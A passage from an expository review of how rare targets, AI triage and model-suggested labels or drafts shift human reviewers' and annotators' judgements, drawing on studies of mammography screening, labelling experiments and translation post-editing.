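Other filters lower prevalence. A platform might have a program delete the obvious violations and send the remaining posts to reviewers. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts break a rule and the program correctly deletes the 900 clearest violations. The remaining 100 make up 1.1% of the queue and look the most like permitted posts. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal observer with a *d′* of 2 would detect 92% of the violations in the original set. In the remaining queue, the same observer would detect 60% if only prevalence changed,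 and 16% if *d′* also fell to 1. A manager who saw reviewers' detection rate drop after the filter was introduced might wrongly blame inattention.

### Misses when true cases are rare

People become stricter about calling something a target when targets are rare, a pattern called the *prevalence effect*. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it for visual search in 2005. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

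*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Observers used a stricter criterion at low prevalence, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while *d′* showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the largest and most precise studies found the smallest shifts. Also, more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified lacked usable data. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1%, the range in which cancer screening and baggage checks operate.

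The best evidence from working conditions comes from a hospital in Boston. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months after the clinic phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

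The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, which would make it harder to attribute the result to motivation. They also point out that nobody can run a perfect comparison, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their daily patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

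Applying the theory in reverse to these figures gives the radiologists a β of about 1.2 in the clinic and 0.6 in the laboratory. They cut β by a factor of about two when prevalence went from 1% to 50%, whereas an ideal observer who weighed misses and false alarms the same way at both prevalences would have cut it by a factor of 99. The formula gets the direction right but greatly overstates the size of the change, at least here, so the 10% and 79% above are not forecasts of what a real team would detect. The same calculation gives a *d′* of roughly 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with only 50 cases of each kind, that difference may be noise.

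Adding more reviewers may not help, because prevalence biases them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each voter has a 49% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 48% of the time, and larger groups do worse. At 25% prevalence, individuals were right more often than not, and voting reduced misses as usual.

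In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues then varied the feedback people received and whether they answered yes or no or gave a probability. They recruited 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images people saw had known answers, which the platform revealed after each response. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of these feedback images, but always 20% of the images that needed labels. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individuals missed between 35% and 40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images. At 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The prevalence people see in feedback can therefore shift their criterion even when the prevalence in the unlabelled images stays the same.

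Much of the information about the missed cells was still in the answers. For the participants who gave probabilities and had 20% blasts in their feedback, Epping and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities using the images with known answers, averaged nine people's adjusted probabilities per image, and found the averages far too low. About three quarters of the images with an average between roughly 29% and 43% were in fact blasts. A further correction, fitted to the averages for the known images, brought misses down to about 9% with only about 3% false alarms. It had the form

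ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *a* × ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) + *b*,

where *r* is the average probability, *f* the corrected one, and *a* and *b* are constants. A positive *b* raises every estimate, which has much the same effect as lowering the criterion after the fact. This would not have worked if the crowd had been unable to tell the cells apart.

Nine-person crowds answering yes or no missed 28% of blasts when blasts made up 20% of the cases in their feedback, and image classifiers trained on their uncorrected labels missed 24%. If a company used such a classifier as its next prefilter, the earlier reviewers' misses would affect which cases new reviewers see.

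### A reading list in which half of the women had cancer

Specialists may flag more cases, both true and false, when a queue is enriched with true ones. Researchers in Sweden took 758 screening mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, half of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy women (373 of 379). Three breast radiologists who read the enriched set without knowing the proportion of cancers caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The researchers suggest that the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag mammograms.

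That is probably part of the explanation. It can't be all of it, because a change of criterion doesn't change *d′*, and these figures imply that *d′* fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. The original radiologists could use biopsy histories and any symptoms the women reported. The study's readers had neither, nor any earlier mammograms for comparison, which may explain some of their extra false alarms.

Six weeks or more later, the same radiologists read the list again with the output of a commercial AI system on screen. Detection fell to 75% and the share of healthy women cleared rose to 86%. They found 16 cancers that they had previously missed and missed 39 that they had previously found. The system's cut-off had been set in an earlier study to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and wasn't tuned for this list. The readers moved towards that setting. Showing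 a model's verdicts to people reading an enriched queue may therefore undo some of the extra readiness to flag cases that the enrichment produced. Wrong advice can also harm detection in particular cases. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a test with 60 mammograms. When the AI wrongly suggested "negative", radiologists working without it had a detection rate 32% higher than those who used it.

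### When people widen the category instead

When true cases become rarer, people can also start to flag items they would previously have passed. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students a long series of dots, from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they reduced the share of dots from the blue half of the range from 50% to 6% in steps. Students then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This still happened when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common, students called a narrower range of colors blue.

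The effect, called *prevalence-induced concept change*, extended beyond colours. As threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In the experiment closest to professional review, students played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became scarce, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced this apparent conflict with the prevalence effect to feedback. In their online version of the dot task, the share of blue dots dropped abruptly from 50% to 10%. Each person did the task both with and without being told after every dot whether the answer was right. The 51 people in the analysis became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and looser when they didn't,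 while *d′* stayed roughly the same in both conditions.

Their explanation is that people can monitor both their answers and their mistakes. People who notice that they keep saying no may start saying yes more often to compensate, and they need no feedback to do this. Feedback also lets people see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say yes less. The order of the conditions also mattered in a further experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes. People who did the feedback condition first stayed strict when feedback stopped, and their category did not widen.

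Being told the prevalence may work like feedback. The students in the blood-cell experiment became stricter even though they received no feedback during the main task, but they had practised with feedback and knew the proportion of blasts in every block. Radiologists also seldom learn the outcome of a reading at once, but they know from experience how rare cancer is. Levari's students, by contrast, learned at most that blue dots would become less common, never how common they were. For search tasks, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item enlarged the strict shift by nearly one standard deviation. In several studies they review, withholding feedback removed or weakened the strict shift without producing a clear shift the other way. People seem to widen a category only when it is fuzzy and they get no feedback.

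Radiologists looking for tumours and baggage screeners looking for guns will probably miss a larger share of them as they become rarer. A moderator who judges harassment, and whose decisions no one checks, may start flagging milder posts as the filter removes the serious ones. Levari and colleagues point out that such drift can hide success. If a better filter halves the number of serious cases and reviewers fill the gap with borderline ones, the count of flagged posts barely changes, and the organisation may think the filter achieved nothing. Having reviewers judge an old set of items with fixed answers again would show whether their standard had changed.

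### Radiologists working behind AI triage

Researchers have tested filtered queues on the largest scale in breast screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites from 2021 to 2023. A program called Vara MG tagged about 57% of the examinations as normal, and radiologists still read them. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the program had rated very suspicious, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist. A woman was in the AI group if at least one radiologist read her examination with the software.

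The tag splits one queue into two with very different prevalence. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. The prevalence effect may explain some of the difference, since people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. But easy images also take less time to read, and the study could not measure reading times in the control group.

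The AI group may have missed some extra cancers among tagged examinations. Its radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where the program tagged examinations but neither radiologist used its viewer for the report, radiologists found 25 in 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The gap is at the edge of what chance would produce, and the groups were not alike because radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. The AI group also did not dismiss tagged examinations more readily. Its radiologists sent about 5% of them to a joint discussion, as in the control group, and recalled slightly more of the women. Even if the gap is real, it amounts to about 16 cancers, while the safety net led to 204 diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the AI group's overall detection rate was 17.6% higher.

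Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial in which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues screened 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. The trial removed examinations that the AI classed as low risk, leaving radiologists to read about a third of the total. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto reports that the recall rate met the test for being no worse than before, but according to the trial's abstract, reproduced on cancer.fr, it failed. A looser criterion for recall would produce both increases. But the radiologists also had AI support on the examinations they read, so the trial can't separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of the advice.

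Other studies found no such rise. In a randomised trial of 105,915 women, AI assigned each examination to one reader or two and also helped with detection. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 29% more cancers detected and no increase in false positives. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that triage reduced recalls by 11% on average.

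Total recalls can fall even when readers flag a larger share of the examinations they see, because unread examinations can't lead to recalls. In the German AI group, tagged examinations accounted for 1,905 of 11,603 recalls, or 16%. If the AI had removed them from the queue, radiologists would have had to recall about 20% more women from the remaining examinations to bring the total back to its old level. A screening programme's total recall rate can therefore hide a substantial change in its readers' criterion. To detect the change, researchers would have to compare how often readers flag the *same* examinations in a mixed list and in a filtered one.

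Some radiologists worry that their criterion may change over years of reading only the difficult cases left after filtering. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article about British hospitals, argues that regular practice with normal images keeps doctors confident in calling an image normal, and suggests sending them a random selection of the X-rays that the software would have cleared. Planting known targets is another option, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that it mainly helped people find the kinds of target planted.

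## How a suggested label pulls an annotator's judgement

Once an item has passed the filter, a suggested label can affect how an annotator judges it. In most experiments that compare labelling with and without suggestions, annotators who see a model's labels choose labels closer to the model's. This does harm only when the suggestions are wrong, so researchers need a way to tell which of the new agreements are mistakes.

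### Four explanations and what each predicts

The oldest account of anchoring is *insufficient adjustment*. People start from the value they are shown, adjust it until it seems plausible, and stop there, usually too early. If this is the cause, estimates should lean towards the anchor even when people know it carries no information. The account suits numbers better than categories, because there is nothing halfway between "noun" and "verb". For categories, the nearest equivalent is keeping any label that seems good enough. If annotators do this, they should reject absurd suggestions but keep ones that are only slightly wrong.

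Another possibility is that annotators *search for confirming evidence*, reading the item for reasons the suggestion could be right. If so, the pull should be strongest on ambiguous items, where a reader can find some support for almost any label, and weak where a single fact determines the label. Extra time would not necessarily help, and annotators might even become more confident in a wrong label after finding reasons for it.

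If annotators are mainly *saving effort*, their decisions should depend on how much more work it takes to reject a suggestion than to accept it. Adding a step to rejection should make them reject fewer suggestions, whether right or wrong. They should also work faster with suggestions than without, and a large enough reward for accuracy should make them more careful.

If annotators follow suggested labels because of *trust in the source*, those who think well of AI should accept more of its mistakes. A run of obvious errors should make all annotators more cautious, and knowing that a suggestion came from a machine should affect how readily they accept it.

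These causes can operate together, and some of their expected effects are the same. A nearly correct label, for example, is also easy to find support for. Experiments on labelling have mostly tested effort and trust, which researchers can vary by changing the form or the instructions.

### How much of a model's error survives review

Whatever the cause, its effect on the finished labels depends on three quantities. If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *u* is undercorrection and *o* is overcorrection, then

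final error = *e* · *u* + (1 − *e*) · *o*.

The first term covers the model's errors that annotators accept, and the second covers its correct labels that they change to wrong ones. The formula assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong label replaces it with the right one. This is always true for yes-or-no labels, but with more options some replacements will be wrong too.

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, and annotators accept half of the wrong ones and reject 2% of the correct ones. The final error rate is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068, or 6.8%. Review removes only about a third of the error, and about three quarters of what remains comes from wrong drafts that annotators accepted.

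Whether the suggestions helped depends on how accurate the annotators would have been without them. With the same *u* and *o*, the final error is 0.02 + 0.48*e*. An annotator who gets 10% of labels wrong unaided benefits from any model with an error rate below about 17%. One who gets 5% wrong benefits only if the model's error rate is below about 6%.

A better model may also make people less watchful. If the model's error rate fell from 10% to 5% but undercorrection rose from 50% to 80%, the final error rate would fall only from 6.8% to 5.9%.

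### Early experiments with grammatical labels

The case for suggested labels began with the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text in which every word has a grammatical label. Fort and Sagot recount in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (2010) that the Treebank's builders reported in 1993 that labelling by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's labels, and led to twice as much disagreement between annotators and about 50% more errors. Similar projects for German, French and Arabic later had annotators correct a program's labels too.

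To find out how good the program had to be, Fort and Sagot trained several versions, on between ten and almost 38,000 sentences, and gave the output to two annotators. In the bias test, both annotators labelled 50 sentences by hand and later labelled them again, half with suggestions from the best version, which was 96.4% accurate, and half with suggestions from one that was 81.6% accurate.

| Annotator | Accuracy of the program | Annotator's accuracy alone | Annotator's accuracy with suggestions |
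|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Stronger | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The stronger annotator lost 2.3 percentage points with the poor program, while the weaker one gained a little with it and more with the good one. The formula predicts roughly this pattern. But each half contained only a little over 500 words, so the stronger annotator's loss amounts to about 12 words.

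Fort and Sagot thought some of those 12 or so mistakes were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions, but felt that working by hand made it easier to overlook things. Correcting the best program's labels took each of them about two and a half minutes per ten sentences, compared with seven and a half minutes by hand for the stronger annotator and eleven and a half for the weaker.

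The kind of error also changed. The stronger annotator made scattered mistakes when working alone. With the best program's suggestions, their mistakes clustered on labelling past participles as adjectives, which the program also tended to do. Accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%, but a program trained on such labels will learn the consistent mistake, whereas it can often still learn the right rule if the mistakes are scattered.

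Later work has mostly confirmed that good suggestions do not lower accuracy overall. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators mark the grammatical structure of Czech sentences by choosing, for each word, the word it depends on and the type of relation. Half the time they started from the output of a parser, a program that does this automatically, and half the time from nothing. No annotator saw the same text twice, which avoids a weakness of Fort and Sagot's design. Without other aids, annotators got 95.0% of the words right when they started from the parser's output and 94.5% when they started from nothing, a difference well within the range of chance. They also worked faster and more consistently with the parser.

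The parser labelled about 91% of words correctly, so the annotators fixed many of its errors. However, two sets of labels can contain the same number of errors but different ones. The totals would also be equal if the parser prevented some careless mistakes and the annotators accepted about as many of the parser's errors.

### Labels for themes and opinions

Grammatical labels follow written rules, but a remark's topic can often be labelled in more than one reasonable way. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggested labels on a topic-labelling task with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. Their main material was 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York in 2022, where residents discussed vaccines and where they had found help during the pandemic. Annotators could choose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus" or "getting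 back to normal".

The control group saw only the quote and the list of labels. Annotators in three other conditions also saw the labels that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 had chosen for the quote. One group saw them in a line headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted as the crowd's answer if at least three of them chose it.

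Annotators took longer with the suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Those with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community's concerns. But they did no better on test questions with clear answers, which annotators failed 11.6% of the time across all conditions.

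Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, it chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. The note about AI made little difference to how often the crowd followed the suggestions. This suggests that trust in AI was not the main cause, unless most people had guessed the source without the note.

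Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's labels as an answer key to grade GPT-4, as developers often do with human labels. They used the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of the unaided crowd and 0.79 against those of the crowd that had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. In the same test, the score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for the label "health education and support" but stayed at 0.81 for "discussion of post-pandemic future", on which the model and the unaided crowd already largely agreed.

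The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. The unaided crowd found four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, but the crowd with text suggestions found 19. Wanting to get back to normal was four times as common as this motive in the unaided labels, but the two were equally common in the assisted labels.

These results don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided annotators had only low to moderate agreement with each other, so a quote could easily support a label that just two of the five noticed. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided crowd. The models may have identified things that hurried people missed, or they may have shared an interpretation of the labels that most people would not accept. Agreement rates alone can't show which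 explanation is right, because there is no answer key for the themes in a conversation.

Experts also move towards suggestions, though crowdworkers might be unusually easy to sway. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), Choi, Akter and colleagues worked with four specialists in international policy who were analysing interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two specialists listed the topics in the interviews without AI suggestions, and their combined list had 27 topics. The other two started from 22 topics proposed by a GPT-4 model from early 2024, and their combined list had 12. They mostly merged or deleted the model's topics and seldom added their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that the model had not proposed in any form. One was policing and surveillance, which the specialists strongly defended in discussion. Another, advocacy by civil society,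 appeared in about 16% of the first-stage material, so the model's omissions weren't all rare topics.

The contrast between 27 and 12 topics overstates the effect on individuals. The specialists without suggestions listed 14 and 21 topics, and those with suggestions listed 14 and 12. The pair with suggestions had six topics in common, so they started with 20 different topics and cut the list to 12 in discussion. With only two people on each side, one person's preference for broad or narrow topics could also account for much of the gap.

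The second stage gives stronger evidence. Each specialist assigned topics from the final list to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Chance-corrected agreement with the model averaged 44% without suggestions and 72% with them. It was higher with suggestions for all four interviews, but by very different amounts, rising from 37% to 84% in one and from 60% to 69% in another. Unlike the crowdworkers, the specialists also worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one specialist who had been interrupted. Saving effort could therefore explain part of the pull on the specialists, but it doesn't explain well the pull on crowdworkers who spent longer on each quote.

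In both of these studies, different people produced the aided and unaided labels for each text. *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) instead followed the same annotators through two rounds of labelling social media comments about housing costs. The annotators recorded how worried each writer was and what the writer blamed. They labelled from scratch in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second. In the second round, they agreed with each other much more and used the labels in different proportions and combinations. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, which suggests that the change came from the annotators rather than the comments. However, the round with suggestions always came second, so practice may have contributed to the agreement.

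### Planted errors in emissions tables

A more direct way to measure undercorrection is to plant wrong suggestions where the right answer is known. Beck and colleagues did this with tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each of their 2,784 participants saw ten tables, each with a statement giving an emissions figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables.

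The researchers varied three things at random. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type the right figure when they rejected a suggested one, while others only had to reject it. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

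People who had just seen three wrong answers in a row were not meaningfully better at catching the next one, which is hard to explain if trust depends on a system's recent record. However, three examples may be too few, and participants may not have recognised them as errors, since nobody told them. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff report in *Pre-annotation Matters* that annotators of an Alsatian dialect did adjust their effort to how good they thought a program's suggestions were. The bonus also had no meaningful effect on accuracy. This is some evidence that people don't follow suggestions mainly to save effort, although the bonus was small and nine out of ten people could expect not to get it.

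Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more favourable to AI and automation accepted more of the wrong suggestions. The sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The trust people bring to the task therefore seems to matter, though the researchers could only measure attitudes, not assign them. The sceptics' advantage in accuracy is also partly due to the mix of items. When four out of seven suggestions are wrong, a person who rejects more of them will tend to score well, but the same habit could lower accuracy if nearly all the suggestions were correct.

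The results of requiring a correction are easy to misread. The abstract presents the requirement as harmful, because people who had to type the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. But they were slightly *more* accurate, at 68% compared with 66%, and a regression that adjusted for differences between participants found no difference in accuracy. The two accounts are compatible because people rejected fewer correct suggestions too. On the seven tables,

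accuracy = [4(1 − *u*) + 3(1 − *o*)] / 7.

If undercorrection rises by three percentage points and overcorrection falls by four, accuracy can stay the same. In signal detection terms, the extra typing made people demand more evidence before they rejected a figure, but it barely changed how well they could tell right figures from wrong ones. The effort-saving account predicts this result.

If the suggestions were more accurate, with only 10% wrong, the same three-point rise in undercorrection and four-point fall in overcorrection would raise overall accuracy by 3.3 points, even though reviewers would miss more of the model's errors. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch those errors should therefore track undercorrection separately from accuracy. Beck and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the requirement "reduced human engagement", but that phrase does not appear in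 the abstract of the version they published in 2026.

The kind of error affected detection much more than any of the three experimental changes did. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that required applying the reporting rules. Each rate comes from very few items because there were only ten tables, but the gap is large. It matters in practice because a simple program could also find mistyped numbers, the errors participants caught most often.

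These misses may not be due to anchoring. Every participant saw suggestions, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistakes without them, and people who don't understand a rule can't apply it either way. In one table, the suggested figure was correct, but only someone who knew two ways of accounting for purchased electricity could tell, and just 21% of participants judged it correctly. Most participants rejected the figure because of their own misunderstanding, so the suggestion had not pulled them towards it.

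### Fewer careless mistakes or more shared ones

The most common finding in this research is that annotators agree more when they have suggestions. The suggestions may remind them of things they would have overlooked, so they make fewer random mistakes and agree on more of the correct answers. Or they may be accepting the same wrong suggestions.

Suggestions can raise accuracy by the same amount whether they help annotators avoid their own mistakes or lead them to share the suggestions' mistakes. Suppose two annotators give yes-or-no labels and each is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the other. They agree on 82% of items. If suggestions help each of them avoid half of these mistakes, and their remaining mistakes are still independent, each is wrong on 5%, they agree on 90.5%, and they make the same mistake on 0.25%. Suppose instead that 10% of the suggestions are wrong, and each annotator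 independently accepts half of the wrong ones and all of the correct ones. Each is again wrong on 5% of items, but they agree on 95% and make the same mistake on 2.5%. Agreement is higher in the second case even though shared mistakes are ten times as common. Any later step that treats the annotators' labels as independent would give the shared answers too much weight.

There is good evidence that suggestions catch careless mistakes. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled short texts in several languages and saw a model's labels only after recording their own, so anchoring could not have affected their first answers. In several cases the model had found something they had missed. For example, they had passed over an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" when looking for texts by vegetarians. These were real oversights that a second look could correct.

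*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) also found little sign of a pull. Two annotators checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 texts, and agreed with the model and with each other between 70% and 80% of the time. When they worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore kept the suggestions for the next 160 texts. But a test with two annotators and 40 texts is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The annotators also did the round without suggestions second, after they had seen how the model used the labels.

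Suggestions can pull people toward choices they would not have made alone, and careless mistakes cannot explain this effect when researchers deliberately bias the suggestions. A hiring experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) used simulated AI recommendations so that the researchers could control the level of bias. Participants showed little bias without recommendations, but they followed severely biased ones around 90% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much of people's agreement with an ordinary, mostly accurate model has the same cause.

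Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, used two sources of suggestions to separate the two explanations. They ran 360 sentences written by learners of English through two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which were about equally accurate but often made different mistakes. For each sentence, one person corrected Turbo's output and another corrected RBG's. A third person analysed the sentence from scratch, and a fourth corrected that analysis. The researchers randomly assigned these roles among five students who had months of experience with the task, and did not tell them whether they were correcting a person's work or a program's.

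Each parser scored much higher against the corrected version that had started from its own output. If people had used the suggestions only to avoid careless mistakes, both corrected versions should have moved towards the same correct analysis, and the two parsers should have scored about equally against each. The table gives the share of words for which the parser chose both the right connection and the right type of relation, according to each answer key.

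| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by people only | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

When parsers were scored against corrected parser output, the parser that had produced the original output scored an average of 3.9 percentage points higher than its rival. The two were equally good by the human standard, so the most likely reason for the gap is that correctors kept some analyses they would not have chosen had they started from the other parser's output. Trust in software is an unlikely cause, because the correctors did not know that the suggestions came from software. They also had to delete a mark on each line to approve it, so they could not accept a suggestion by doing nothing, although accepting it may still have saved them some thinking.

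Both parsers also scored higher against the other's corrected output than against the human analysis, by about 2.5 points on average. This part of the gain may have arisen because the parsers shared mistakes that people accepted, or because both were right where the human analysts had made errors.

To find out, the fifth student compared the versions wherever they differed, without knowing the source of each. When the corrector had accepted an analysis that only one parser proposed, the judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time, depending on the parser and the kind of label, so most of those acceptances were errors. When both parsers had proposed the same analysis, the judges preferred the human version only 52% to 58% of the time, so the accepted suggestions were nearly as good as the human answers.

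Across all the differences, the judges preferred the human version in 57% to 64% of cases, which seems to contradict the Penn Treebank's finding that corrected labels are better. Part of the explanation is that two people worked on each human version and only one on each corrected version, whereas in the Penn Treebank study no second person checked the labels made by hand. Berzak and colleagues did not set out to test whether one person correcting a parser's output does better than one person working alone, which a project with a fixed budget would need to know. Their comparison of the two parsers does not have this imbalance, because one person corrected each parser's output.

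Researchers could use the same design for themes and opinions, which have no answer key. They could give one group GPT-4's suggestions and another group Llama's, and check whether each group's labels lean towards its own model. A difference between the groups would show that the suggestions influenced the labels, which can't be seen from agreement rates. The method would miss any mistake that both models make, because both groups would move to the same wrong label, and this would look the same as both models correcting a human oversight. Berzak and colleagues found that when two parsers from 2016 proposed the same analysis, it was good enough that they suggested having people check only those shared analyses and label the rest from scratch. That plan is riskier with language models if, as Goel and colleagues found, the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more.

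## How a drafted text limits what an editor corrects

An editor who doubts a drafted sentence must think of an alternative, whereas an annotator who doubts a suggested label can pick another from a list. The draft has also already set which points the text mentions, their order, and how much space each gets. Editors may receive translations, doctors' notes, answers to patients and replies to hate speech as machine-produced drafts. Correcting such a draft instead of writing from scratch is called *post-editing*.

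### One letter with three errors

Suppose a program drafts a letter after a phone call between a doctor and a patient. During the call, the patient said she had been coughing for three weeks, took 5 mg of amlodipine a day, and had once got a rash from penicillin. The draft reads: "Mrs Hall has had a cough since three weeks. She takes 10 mg of amlodipine a day. I have prescribed an antibiotic and will call her on Friday."

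"Since three weeks" is a wording error that an editor can catch by reading the letter alone. The dose is a factual error, and the editor has to check the recording to catch it because the sentence reads well and 10 mg is an ordinary dose, but the editor can at least see that there is a number to check.

The letter omits the rash, and nothing in the text hints that it is missing. An editor could check every sentence against the recording, correct the dose, and still approve a letter that doesn't mention penicillin. To find the omission, the editor must start from the recording and look for each fact in the letter. An editor who knows that any letter about antibiotics should mention allergies might also think to ask. Either way, the editor needs something besides the draft. The editor must also judge whether a missing fact matters, since some facts, such as what the patient said about the weather,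 don't belong in the letter.

These differences make undercorrection harder to measure in texts than in labels. Researchers need a list of everything wrong with the draft, and a list compiled by reading only the draft will miss what the draft left out. An editor may also notice that a dose of 10 mg is wrong and change it to 15 mg, which is also wrong. The formula for suggested labels assumed that anyone who rejects a wrong answer supplies the right one, so studies of post-editing need a separate category for errors that the editor noticed but didn't fix.

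### Machine errors that translators accept

Translators have been correcting machine drafts for longer than most professions. In *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, Picinini and Ueffing (2017) examined English product descriptions from eBay that a Microsoft system had translated into Portuguese. The system was statistical, a type that predates today's neural networks. One translator corrected its output, and another language expert then corrected the result. The researchers looked for machine errors that the first translator had left uncorrected, excluding a stretch of text that this person had evidently rushed or skipped.

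Picinini and Ueffing found 270 errors that the translator had accepted in 14,986 words, or 18 per thousand. From their own experience, they considered two per thousand the limit for a high-quality translation. In 54 cases, the system had chosen the wrong sense of a word, such as translating "the bar", meaning lawyers, as a place to drink. The translator had also missed 16 omissions but only four additions. This fits the idea that missing words are harder to notice than extra ones, but the system may have dropped words more often than it added them. Picinini and Ueffing don't report how many errors the translator fixed, so readers can't calculate what share of either type went uncorrected. They also studied only one translator and had no unaided translation for comparison.

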